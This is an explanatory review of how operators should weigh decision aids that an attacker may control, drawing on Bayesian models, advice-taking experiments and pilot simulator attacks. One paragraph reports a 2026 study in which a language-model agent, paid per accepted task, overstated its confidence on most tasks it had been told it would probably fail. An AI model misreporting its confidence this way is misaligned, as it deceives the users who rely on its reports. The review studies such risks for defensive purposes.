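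Suspicion of tampering can also justify acting when the aid raises no alarm. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for taking precautions is then 1%, so the operator should take them unless the absence of an alarm brings the probability below that. If the aid is intact, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to 0.6%, and the operator can forgo precautions. If tampering would suppress alarms, the probability stays above 1% once q, the probability of tampering, passes about 9%.

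Tampering makes an aid less useful even to a perfectly calibrated operator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are real threats, and a false alarm again counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 3. Ignoring the aid leads to a loss of 150 units, all from misses. Obeying the intact aid reduces the loss to 62.5, a saving of 87.5. If an adversary who always raises the alarm controls the aid 5% of the time, obeying it is still the best policy, but the loss rises to 107 and the saving falls by about half, to 43. Discounting prevents the operator from acting on worthless alarms, but it cannot recover the information lost to tampering.

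Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured the same kind of loss with a language model. In their game, a user can do a task herself at some cost or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent reports how confident it is and earns a fee whenever the user accepts, whether or not it succeeds. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a wrong report could not be an honest mistake. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this reporting destroys 68% of what the user could have gained from delegating, and that even the most sophisticated user could not recover 71% of that loss. The agent's incentive was to earn fees, not to harm the user, so a hostile aid could presumably do worse.

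### How an alarm or an anomaly should change q

The compromise probability, q, should change as evidence comes in. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) models a device, such as a driverless car, that receives commands from a cloud service that an attacker may control. After each message, the device updates q by Bayes' rule. If a compromised service would send that message with probability A and an intact one would send it with probability B, the new compromise probability is qA / [qA + (1 − q)B].

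An alarm is itself evidence of tampering. The intact example aid sounds in 9.25% of cases, counting both hits and false alarms, while an adversary who always alarms sounds it every time, so a single alarm raises q from 10% to 55%. The 25% chance of a threat in the earlier table already allows for this. An operator who raised q to 55% and then used it to discount the same alarm would count the suspicion twice and wrongly arrive at 8%. The 8% figure is correct for the next alarm if it concerns a separate case and the adversary would still be in control, so a crew may be right to believe its second terrain alarm of the night less than its first.

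Suppression takes much longer to detect, because an intact aid is also silent most of the time. One silent case raises q only from 10% to 11%. After 30 consecutive silent cases, in which an intact aid would have given about three alarms, q reaches 67%. An operator who waits for suspicious outputs will therefore notice forged alarms long before missing ones. To catch suppression early, someone has to track how often the aid should have sounded.

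Other anomalies work in the same way. Suppose q is 2%. An alarm then means a 41% chance of a threat, and the operator should act. Now suppose the aircraft's clock jumps by several minutes. If such a jump is ten times as likely under spoofing as without it, q rises to 17%, and the next alarm means only a 19% chance of a threat. That is below the 25% threshold, so after the clock jump the operator should no longer act on the alarm.

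An anomaly raises q less if it often happens without tampering, as centrifuge failures did at Natanz. Arghal and colleagues prove that, because of a related problem, honest reporting cannot be a stable outcome in their game. If users believed that the agent always reported honestly, they would blame every failure on bad luck, and a dishonest agent could then bluff without harming its reputation.

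Some evidence suggests that people update this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people simultaneously revise their belief in a claim and in the reliability of its sources, including sources that share a background. The results supported a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a report of something improbable also counts as evidence about whoever reported it. The participants judged sources that might be unreliable, which is easier than judging a source that may be hostile and knows it is being judged.

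### What a second aid adds

Suppose a second aid of the same quality also sounds an alarm. If both aids were certain to be intact, the two alarms would raise the probability of a threat to 94%. If q is 10% and the adversary always triggers the alarm, the probability depends on whether one attack can corrupt both aids.

| Aids that all sound the alarm | Each compromised independently | One attack compromises all |
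|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 30% |
| 3 | 93% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 25% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 18% |

In the right-hand column, the second alarm adds five points, but the third removes some of them, and five agreeing alarms are no stronger evidence of a threat than one. This is because an intact aid misses one threat in ten, so the more aids there are, the less likely it is that all of them catch the same threat, while an adversary who controls them all can make them agree every time.

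*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found this effect in several other settings, including police line-ups. Using error rates from experiments, the paper assumes that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If one in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. The paper compares this with an ancient Jewish rule under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had condemned.

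One silent aid can therefore strengthen the case for a threat. If a single attack on the aids would make all three in the example sound, two alarms and one silence rule out that attack, and the probability of a threat is 64%, compared with 28% when all three sound. This inference depends on the assumption that the attack would make all three sound, and an adversary who knew that operators reasoned this way would leave one silent.

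A second channel that the adversary cannot reach avoids the problem. When the suspect aid sounds, the probability of a threat is 25%. It rises to 86% if a second aid of equal quality, known to be secure, also sounds, and falls to 3% if the secure aid stays silent. Even a poor aid helps if it is secure. Agreement from one with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the probability to 54%, while agreement from an excellent aid that shares the first one's weakness raises it only to 30%. An operator choosing where to look next should usually prefer a crude but separate source, such as a pressure altimeter or the view from the window, to another screen fed by the same receiver.

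### An enemy who tells the truth until it matters

The adversary considered so far follows a fixed habit, but economists have also studied one who chooses when to deceive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, when only the adviser's conduct can reveal which. An enemy has good reason to give accurate, valuable information at first, because this builds credibility that it can later "cash in" with a lie. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who apply the idea to secret intelligence sources, the models that followed Sobel's typically have a period of trust-building before the exploitation starts.

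The enemy has to weigh what a lie would gain now against what it could gain later if operators still trusted the aid. Suppose that a successful lie is worth 1 in a routine case and 50 in a critical one, that one case in a hundred is critical, and that operators will never believe the aid again after a lie. Suppose also that the defenders have a 1% chance in each case of happening to remove the tampering. An enemy who waits then has about an even chance of reaching a critical case first, so waiting is worth about 25, compared with 1 for lying now in a routine case. Lying early would be the better choice only if the defenders removed the tampering in roughly half of all cases.

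If a compromised aid behaves exactly like an intact one until the critical case, a good record is equally probable from either, so q, the probability that the aid is compromised, stays at 10% even after a thousand correct outputs. An operator who assumes that a compromised aid would lie about half the time will lower q far too much, to 0.3% after five correct outputs.

The discount should therefore also depend on the stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an enemy controls the aid, but that this enemy would tamper with only one routine case in a hundred. Then the chance that tampering has made a given routine output false is 0.1%, and operators should give a routine alarm almost full weight, 48%. In a critical case, they should give the same aid's alarm only 25%. Operators therefore have to trust the aid less in critical cases, even though that is when they most want its help and when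 its recent record looks best.

Ignoring the aid completely in critical cases would not be a stable policy, because an enemy would then gain nothing by waiting and might as well lie early. But if enemies all lied early, an aid that had passed the early cases would deserve trust. In the stable outcome of such games, the enemy sometimes lies before the critical moment, and the operator only partly trusts the aid when that moment comes. An operator can't compute the exact balance in a cockpit, but it is clear enough that trust should be lower at critical moments, and experiments on attack timing can test whether people lower it.

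The enemy in Sobel's model must also be able to recognise a critical case when it comes and lie in it. Someone broadcasting false satellite signals from a distant base can do neither with a particular airliner. The model fits an intruder inside the aid's software, or a compromised AI adviser, much better.

### Several advisers, some of them hostile

When an operator or a computer combines many reports, it may be enough to know roughly how many of the sources are hostile, without knowing which ones or what they want. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) look for the rule for combining reports that does best in the worst case. They assume that the honest experts are equally accurate and report truthfully, while up to k adversarial experts can see the truth and everyone's reports, and can conspire. They judge a rule by its regret, which is how much worse it does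 than an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related.

If the loss is the distance between forecast and truth, the best rule is to discard the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest, as sports judges already do. Here k is the maximum number of aids that could be hostile. With seven aids, of which at most two are hostile, the operator sets aside two alarms and two silences. If five aids had sounded, the three remaining reports are all alarms and the forecast is 100%. If four had sounded, two of the remaining three are alarms and the forecast is 67%. Under squared loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the best rule is similar but slightly more complicated. Guo and Kong tested their rules on image classifiers and found that they beat majority voting and simple averaging, most clearly under squared loss.

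The regret depends on the share of hostile experts and does not fall as the total number of experts grows. Buying twenty aids instead of ten adds no protection if the adversary can corrupt the same fraction of them.

Several of the assumptions are hard to meet in an operations room. The rule discards k reports at each end, so it needs more than 2k sources and cannot help a crew with two instruments, one of which may be hostile. Guo and Kong also assume that one honest alarm makes the threat more likely than not. Alarms about rare dangers seldom do, and even after an alarm from the example aid, the probability of a threat is only 49%. Without Guo and Kong's restrictions on how the experts' information is related and what the experts may report, a small group of adversaries can do serious damage. Finally, k is the number of hostile sources, not attackers, so if all the aids depend on one satellite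 signal, a single spoofer may control every one of them.

### What if nobody can estimate q?

An obvious objection is that q is a made-up number, because operators have no record of past attacks to count and a skilled attacker leaves no trace. If so, a formula that needs q to the nearest percentage point is of little use.

Statisticians who distrust such estimates often use rules that guard against the worst case. In 1965 Peter Huber considered a test between two hypotheses in which some fraction of the observations may have been replaced by arbitrary values. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test multiplies the ratios of all the observations together, so one bad observation can outweigh many good ones. If nine readings each halve the odds of a threat and a tenth, forged, multiplies them by 1,000, the odds roughly double. Huber clipped each ratio at an upper and a lower limit. With an upper limit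 of 10, the same ten readings multiply the odds by about 0.02. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that he proved clipping, with the right limits, is the best possible defence against the worst contamination. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes later work that extends the guarantees to contamination that changes in response to earlier observations, as a thinking adversary's would.

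But the right limits depend on the contaminated fraction, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out, so Huber's test still needs a number much like q. The paper proposes a test that doesn't need this number, in which each observation in effect counts equally, however extreme it is. This works because there are many observations and most of them are sound, but neither condition holds for an operator with one alarm and a minute to respond.

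For a single aid, a strict worst-case rule means always rejecting its advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, ignoring the aid results in a loss of 150 units whatever the adversary does. Obeying it results in a loss of 62.5 if the aid is intact, but as much as 1,100 if an adversary reverses every output. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome will therefore ignore the aid, even if the chance of an attack is one in a million. The rule requires no estimate of q because it effectively sets q to 1. Worst-case rules are more reasonable when there are several sources and good reason to think an adversary controls only a few.

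The alternative is to leave q unspecified and calculate the value at which the decision would change. Analysts of security spending do this when they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack. They work out how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, and leave officials to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower. RAND used this break-even method to assess new rules for crossing US land borders.

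In the worked example, where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even q for an alarm is 9.9% if the adversary always alarms and 8.4% if the adversary always says the opposite of the truth. No other behaviour gives a lower figure. An operator who is confident that q is below 8% can therefore act on the alarm without working out what the adversary wants, and has no need to narrow down an estimate of 1% to 5%. If the estimate is 5% to 30%, the decision depends on where q falls in that range, so it is worth taking a minute to look for signs of tampering.

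Mistakes near the break-even point also cause only small losses. If q is 15% but the operator acts believing it is below 10%, the expected loss is a fifth of the loss from one false alarm. An operator who treats an intact aid as compromised, and so holds back when it sounds an alarm, loses nearly five times as much.

The break-even approach is weakened by its assumption that the base rate of threats is known. If 10% of cases are real threats instead of 5%, the break-even q for an adversary who always alarms rises from 10% to 27%. If only 2% are, it falls to about half a percent, and almost any suspicion of tampering is enough to stop the operator from acting. In a new conflict, the base rate may be as uncertain as q, so operators should calculate the break-even for a high and a low base rate and compare the results with high and low estimates of q.

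Pawlick and colleagues treat q as the share of time the attacker controls the system, which gives a way to estimate it. In their model, the attacker breaks in and the defender resets the system at intervals, and neither sees the other's moves. If the defender resets at least as often as the attacker breaks in, q is half the ratio of break-ins to resets. Equal frequencies give a q of 50%. To keep q below 10%, the defender has to reset the system more than five times as often as the attacker breaks in. The attacker's frequency is still a guess, but security staff may find it easier to discuss whether break-ins happen monthly or yearly than to estimate a probability directly.

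How hard an attacker tries depends in turn on what the operator is willing to believe. In the model of Pawlick and colleagues, the car compares each command from the cloud with what its own steering would do, and classes the command as high-risk if the two differ by more than a set amount. In their worked example, the car still trusts low-risk commands at values of q where it rejects high-risk ones. In *iSTRICT* (2018), a later model with several cloud services, controlling a service is worth less to attackers who can use it only to send commands that do little harm, so they try less hard to gain control and q falls. However, the car also rejects genuine high-risk commands, including one to swerve around something its own sensors have missed.

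## How do people discount an aid that errs by accident?

Operators rarely calculate how much to discount an aid's advice, but psychologists have measured how much they do discount it, mostly in experiments where the advice is wrong by chance. These experiments provide a baseline for judging how operators behave when the aid is under attack.

### How researchers measure the discount

The usual measure of how much people use numerical advice is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate i, sees an adviser's estimate a and gives a final estimate f. The weight is (f − i)/(a − i), so 0 means the participant ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. In a sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), someone dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then sees an adviser's estimate of 1830. Changing the answer to 1885 would mean a weight of 20/75, or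 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct year.

The average weight in Yaniv's first study was also 0.27. Thirty students answered 15 such questions, with a bonus for accuracy, and their advisers were other students who knew about as much as they did. The weights that would have made their answers most accurate averaged 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to underweight advice egocentric discounting. The advice still cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it more weight would have reduced the error by only a few per cent more.

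People also respond rather weakly to the quality of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. If the participant's and adviser's errors are independent and unbiased, participants should move 20% of the way when the adviser's typical error is twice their own, and 80% when it is half their own.

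The average weight people give to advice can hide very different behaviour. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and distinguished between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that ten operators each move three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or that three adopt it completely and seven ignore it. Someone who corrupted the advice would shift all ten judgements slightly in the first case and fully control three in the second.

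When advice is yes or no, people can't move partway toward it. Researchers can count how often the final decision agrees with the aid, but this overstates the aid's influence because people often would have given the same answer without it. The switching rate is more informative because it counts only people who first disagreed with the aid and then changed their answer.

A third method compares people's sensitivity (d′) when using an aid with the best they could have achieved. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue, when the split was about 52 to 48. Participants knew their aid was right 93% of the time. If the person and the aid err independently, the best possible combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. In the first experiment,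 the aid raised participants' d′ by about 0.5, whereas ideal use would have raised it by about 1.5. With the aid, participants were right in about 90% of cases, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports similarly inefficient use of aids when people compare faces. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People apparently don't increase their reliance enough when an aid is better or they need it more. This underuse gives some protection if an adversary takes over an excellent aid, because its users never gave it full weight. But people who respond weakly to an aid's quality may also be slow to rely on it less when that quality collapses.

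### Does an aid have to be 70% reliable?

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that people do worse with an aid that is less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. Other researchers have used this figure to design experiments. For example, Yang, Schemanske and Searle chose aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable because of it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

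Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. This fits the threshold, but the worst aid may simply have provided too little information to help. An unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5. An operator whose own d′ is 2 could reach at most 2.06 with its help, a gain too small to notice. An operator with no other evidence could use the same aid to improve from 50% correct to 60%. The minimum useful reliability therefore depends on how well the operator performs without the aid.

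An operator who gave a poor aid its proper weight would lose only time and attention by having it. So if people do worse with an aid than without one, they are probably giving it too much weight or too much attention.

The 70% figure is a poor test of whether to use an aid that may be compromised. An aid that is right 90% of the time when intact and always wrong under attack stays above 70% accuracy until attacks affect about 22% of cases. In the earlier example, where a miss was three times as bad as a false alarm, the operator had to stop acting on alarms at less than half that attack rate.

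### Errors move trust more than successes do

Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a series of pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants then chose which of two pictures they had seen before. After answering, they saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
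|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One error cancelled out roughly three correct recommendations. Yaniv and Kleinberger found a similar asymmetry with human advisers, who gained reputations quickly but lost good ones more easily than they gained them.

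This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose a participant thinks an aid is either 90% or 70% reliable. A correct recommendation multiplies the odds that it is the better aid by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while an error divides those odds by three, so it takes more than four correct recommendations to make up for one error. The difference between the fourth and sixth rows of the table is harder to justify. The aid made the same mistake in both, but participants lost more trust when they had followed its recommendation. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias.

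Losing trust quickly helps an operator if an adversary has taken control of the aid. It also helps an adversary who wants people to abandon a sound aid, because a few conspicuous errors can undo a long good record. But trust falls only when people find out about the errors. Yang's participants learned the result within seconds, whereas a doctor reading scans may not learn of a missed tumour for months, if ever.

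Higher stakes may slow these changes in trust. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 245 people judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI model that was right in 15 of 20 cases. Some participants lost 5 points for a wrong decision and others lost 20. Trust, inferred from how often people accepted the advice, was steadier among those who stood to lose more. Steady trust makes it harder to drive operators away from a sound aid with one planted error, but it could also delay their response when somebody takes over an aid at a critical moment.

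### Why people both abandon aids and follow them blindly

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, then chose whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Seeing the model's mistakes made them less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

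In other experiments, people followed an aid that was plainly wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed the system's faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against other readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were the least likely to check.

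A minority had looked at all the necessary readings and still followed the aid. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch suggest, based on their experiments, that some people see the contradictory evidence and discount it, while others look at it without taking it in. Requiring operators to open a second display would therefore not guarantee that they use the information on it.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because an operator could follow an aid's error without noticing it and still abandon the aid after seeing a later one. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's errors and had to choose between it and a person, with no option to give it partial weight. In the life-support studies, operators could see the error only if they looked for it. In Yang's experiment, 63 of the 75 participants gave up a correct answer at least once after a wrong recommendation, though their trust fell when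 they learned the result.

Language models can make errors harder to see because a wrong answer may be as well written as a correct one. In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In an experiment with 308 people, also published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions were accidental, and an adversary who controlled the text could remove them.

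### False alarms, missed threats and the cry-wolf effect

If Meyer's distinction holds, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tested this in simulated drone flights while recording where people looked. Two groups had monitors that were 60% reliable, but one group's monitor erred mostly by giving false alerts and the other's mostly by missing faults. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

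Compliance and reliance are not completely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. One likely reason is that a false alarm interrupts the operator, whereas a missed fault may go unnoticed for some time.

Relying less on the aid is partly useful under attack, because an operator who no longer trusts the absence of an alarm will check the raw data more often and may catch a threat the aid has missed. But this takes attention from other work. If the adversary can only forge alarms, the extra checking is wasted, since the absence of an alarm is as trustworthy as before.

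The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond slowly, or not at all, to a true alarm because they have heard too many false ones. Bartlett and McCarley describe probability matching, the habit of obeying an aid about as often as it is right, which earlier researchers had observed in people who could not see the raw data. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an operator who obeys every alarm is right 75% of the time, but one who obeys a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time. The alarms of the invented aid that watches for a rare threat are true only 9% of the time, so an operator who matched that rate would ignore about ten in every eleven real threats that set off the alarm.

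Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to discount an aid. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft on conflicting courses. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they were already watching the aircraft on radar.

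These controllers had an advantage over a crew hearing a terrain alarm in cloud because more than half of their alerts were true and they could see the traffic for themselves. The facilities in the study may also have differed in other ways, so it does not prove that false alerts are harmless. But it suggests that an adversary would find it harder to use false alerts to make operators ignore real ones when the operators can check the situation for themselves.

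People may also discount an alarm if it sounds the same as one that is often false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns of this cry-wolf effect after analysing 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa. The two parts of a cockpit's terrain-warning system also share a voice.

### When distrust spreads to sound equipment

An operator who sees one unit fail may lose trust in others that work properly. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, and *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) describes it in a simulated aviation task. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues doubted that experienced operators would react the same way.

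*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment that put 13 fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, a pilot watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was faulty. The pilots found the faulty drone more work to deal with, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly. An experiment with only 13 pilots could easily have missed a small effect, and Lyons, one of the researchers, called for replication.

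Whether a failure in one drone should make the operator distrust the others depends on its cause. A loose sensor on one drone is no evidence against the others. But suppose the operator thinks the cause is equally likely to be a loose sensor or an intruder who controls a data link that all four drones share. Then the operator should assume a 50% chance that the other three are compromised, however well they are performing. Judging each drone by its own performance works well for separate accidental faults, but an intruder who controlled all four could exploit this approach by corrupting only one at first.

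### Stated trust and actual use

Most of these studies either asked people how much they trusted an aid or watched what they did with it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, did both with 17 US Army aviators. In four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others.

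Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it. They also used the 70% and 90% versions at similar rates. Workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt. They rated it at 20.8 on average when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. They mainly delegated the tracking and resource tasks, which needed constant attention.

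The sample was too small to rule out a link between trust and use, and a narrow range of reliability made any link harder to detect. In other experiments, people have relied more on aids they trusted. Still, an adversary might be able to increase compliance just by keeping the crew busy, without increasing their trust in the aid, and a trust questionnaire might not reveal the change.

### How suspicion differs from low trust

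People's habit of discounting advice may be a rough defence against deception. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that the habit looks wasteful only in laboratories where advisers are honest, because trusting the wrong person in ordinary life can do serious harm. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires people to suspect a particular adviser.

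Yaniv's third study tested how well this habit protects people from false advice. A computer generated advice for 76 students by adding or subtracting 15 to 75 years from their own estimates, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The better-informed students gave the misleading advice an average weight of 0.23, compared with 0.31 for advice that pointed towards the truth. They could partly tell the two apart, but still moved almost a quarter of the way towards the misleading advice. They also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimates. This would limit the effect of a large falsehood, but not of one that grew in small steps, like the false position that led the yacht's crew off course.

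Suspicion is more selective than habitual discounting. In 2014 Philip Bobko, Alex Barelka and Leanne Hirshfield defined it as a temporary state that combines uncertainty, a perception that somebody may intend harm, and increased mental activity, such as a search for other explanations. A suspicious operator does not yet know what is happening and wants to find out, whereas one with low trust may be certain that the aid is bad and stop using it.

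Officers at two Patriot batteries in 2003 differed in a similar way. Those who ignored fifteen missile tracks had low trust. The others checked a track's flight data and held their fire, and suspicion can prompt that kind of search. Their check could have confirmed a real missile as well as exposed a false one.

In the earlier formula, an operator with low trust has a poor opinion of the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate, while a suspicious operator assigns a higher q and wonders what the adversary wants. Common questionnaires do not always separate the two. Yang and Ranes both used a 12-item scale that covers whether an aid is "deceptive" or "underhanded" as well as whether it is dependable and reliable. If researchers add the answers together, an operator who thinks an aid is inaccurate but free of tampering can get the same score as one who thinks it is accurate but under hostile control.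 The first operator should give all the aid's advice less weight, while the second should look for an independent channel.

Suspicion also takes time and attention, because operators have to search for explanations, and those who suspect every anomaly may neglect the task itself. Operators are least able to search when they are busy, which is also when the Army aviators were most likely to accept a prompt.

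## What do pilots do when their instruments are attacked, and does a warning help?

Two research teams have attacked pilots' instruments in flight simulators, whereas in most experiments on discounting, the aid errs only by chance. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues reported how 30 airline pilots responded to three attacks. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (2018), Gontar, Homans and colleagues used only one, simpler attack, but their study is the better test of whether warnings help because they gave pilots a warning that was true for some and false for others.

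Gontar and colleagues argue that an attack is harder to handle than an ordinary fault. When a hydraulic system leaks, pilots receive an alert about low pressure, expect another about low fluid, can predict how the aircraft will behave and have a checklist. During an attack, they may not know which readings to believe, whether the checklist applies or what will go wrong next. The researchers use Stefano Grazioli's model of how people detect deception, in which someone notices a reading that contradicts their expectations, thinks of possible explanations, tests each one and then decides whether the information is deceptive. A pilot who never thinks of an attack cannot test for one. In the earlier formula, that pilot's compromise probability q is zero, so no evidence can raise it.

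### False terrain warnings and false landing guidance

The pilots in the 2020 experiment all flew the Airbus A320 or had recently moved from it to larger Airbus aircraft. Each flew alone between two airports, while the experimenter pressed buttons on request and played the air traffic controller. After a practice flight, each pilot made three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack and followed by an interview.

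In one flight, a false "pull up" warning sounded about 500 feet above the ground on the final approach to Birmingham. It imitated an alarm from the basic part of the terrain-warning system, which GPS spoofing does not affect. Pilots who had learned in spoofed airspace to trust this part would have had no protection here, because a channel that is unaffected by one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

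Pilots normally respond to the warning with a steep climb, but below 1,000 feet they may continue if they are certain of their position. Twenty of the 30 pilots climbed away, most before descending another 100 feet, and said procedure had made the choice automatic. The other ten landed. Seven of these had recognised the warning as false, and five said the good weather had allowed them to ignore it.

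Of the 20 pilots who had obeyed the first false alarm and climbed away, 11 switched the terrain warning system off before their second approach. The other nine heard the alarm again, and eight of them landed while it was still sounding. The ninth climbed away again, then switched the system off on the third approach. Twelve pilots therefore ended the flight without terrain warnings, and none of them said they would trust the system later in the flight.

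Obeying the first warning was sensible, since a needless second approach does little harm compared with a crash. Smith and colleagues estimate that a second approach uses a little over $200 of extra fuel in a Boeing 737, at 2019 prices, although it also causes delay and extra work. Ignoring the second warning was reasonable too, because the ground was flat, the pilots could see where they were and the alarm had already been wrong in the same place. Ignoring the alarm affected only a landing the pilots could check by eye, whereas switching it off would also have left them without it if they had then needed to divert to an airport among mountains. The pilots who switched it off did so because the noise distracted them, and distraction at 500 feet is also a safety concern.

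Another attack raised no alarm. The instrument landing system uses one radio signal to guide an aircraft's direction and another, the glideslope, to guide its angle of descent. The simulated attacker replaced the glideslope with one that led to a point two kilometres too far along the runway, which kept the aircraft about 350 feet too high. Pilots have an independent check once they can see the lights beside the runway, which show two red and two white on the correct path and four white when the aircraft is too high.

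Twenty-six pilots aborted the landing, at an average height of 930 feet and little more than a minute before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed normal until the lights came into view. The other four realised they were too high, corrected their descent and landed. Several pilots pointed out that the attack would have been much harder to detect in fog, and more dangerous if the false path had ended short of the runway.

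The 26 then had to choose another way to land:

| Guidance used for the next approach | Pilots |
|---|---|
| GPS | 9 |
| The landing system's direction signal, without the glideslope | 8 |
| The view from the window | 6 |
| A controller's radar | 2 |
| Another radio beacon | 1 |

The eight who kept the direction signal discounted only the part they had found to be wrong. They were right about this attack, but someone able to forge one signal might also have forged the other. The nine who changed to GPS chose a source that an attacker can also falsify. Smith and colleagues suggest that an attacker might deliberately drive crews from one kind of approach to another that is also under attack. A controller's radar or a clear view of the runway was safer, because neither depends on a navigation signal that the aircraft receives.

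Some pilots correctly decided that the fault was on the ground, so they continued to trust the aircraft's own equipment, which was working properly.

### How many false collision warnings before pilots step down?

The third attack was on the collision-avoidance system, which gave crews near Washington false commands in March 2025. If another aircraft comes fairly close, the pilots see it marked on a display and hear the word "traffic". If it comes closer, the system commands them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate these manoeuvres automatically, and pilots must obey within seconds.

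Pilots can choose between three settings. The full setting gives traffic alerts and commands, the middle setting gives alerts only, and standby turns the system off. A pilot cannot partly follow a command to climb, so changing the setting is the main way to act on partial distrust.

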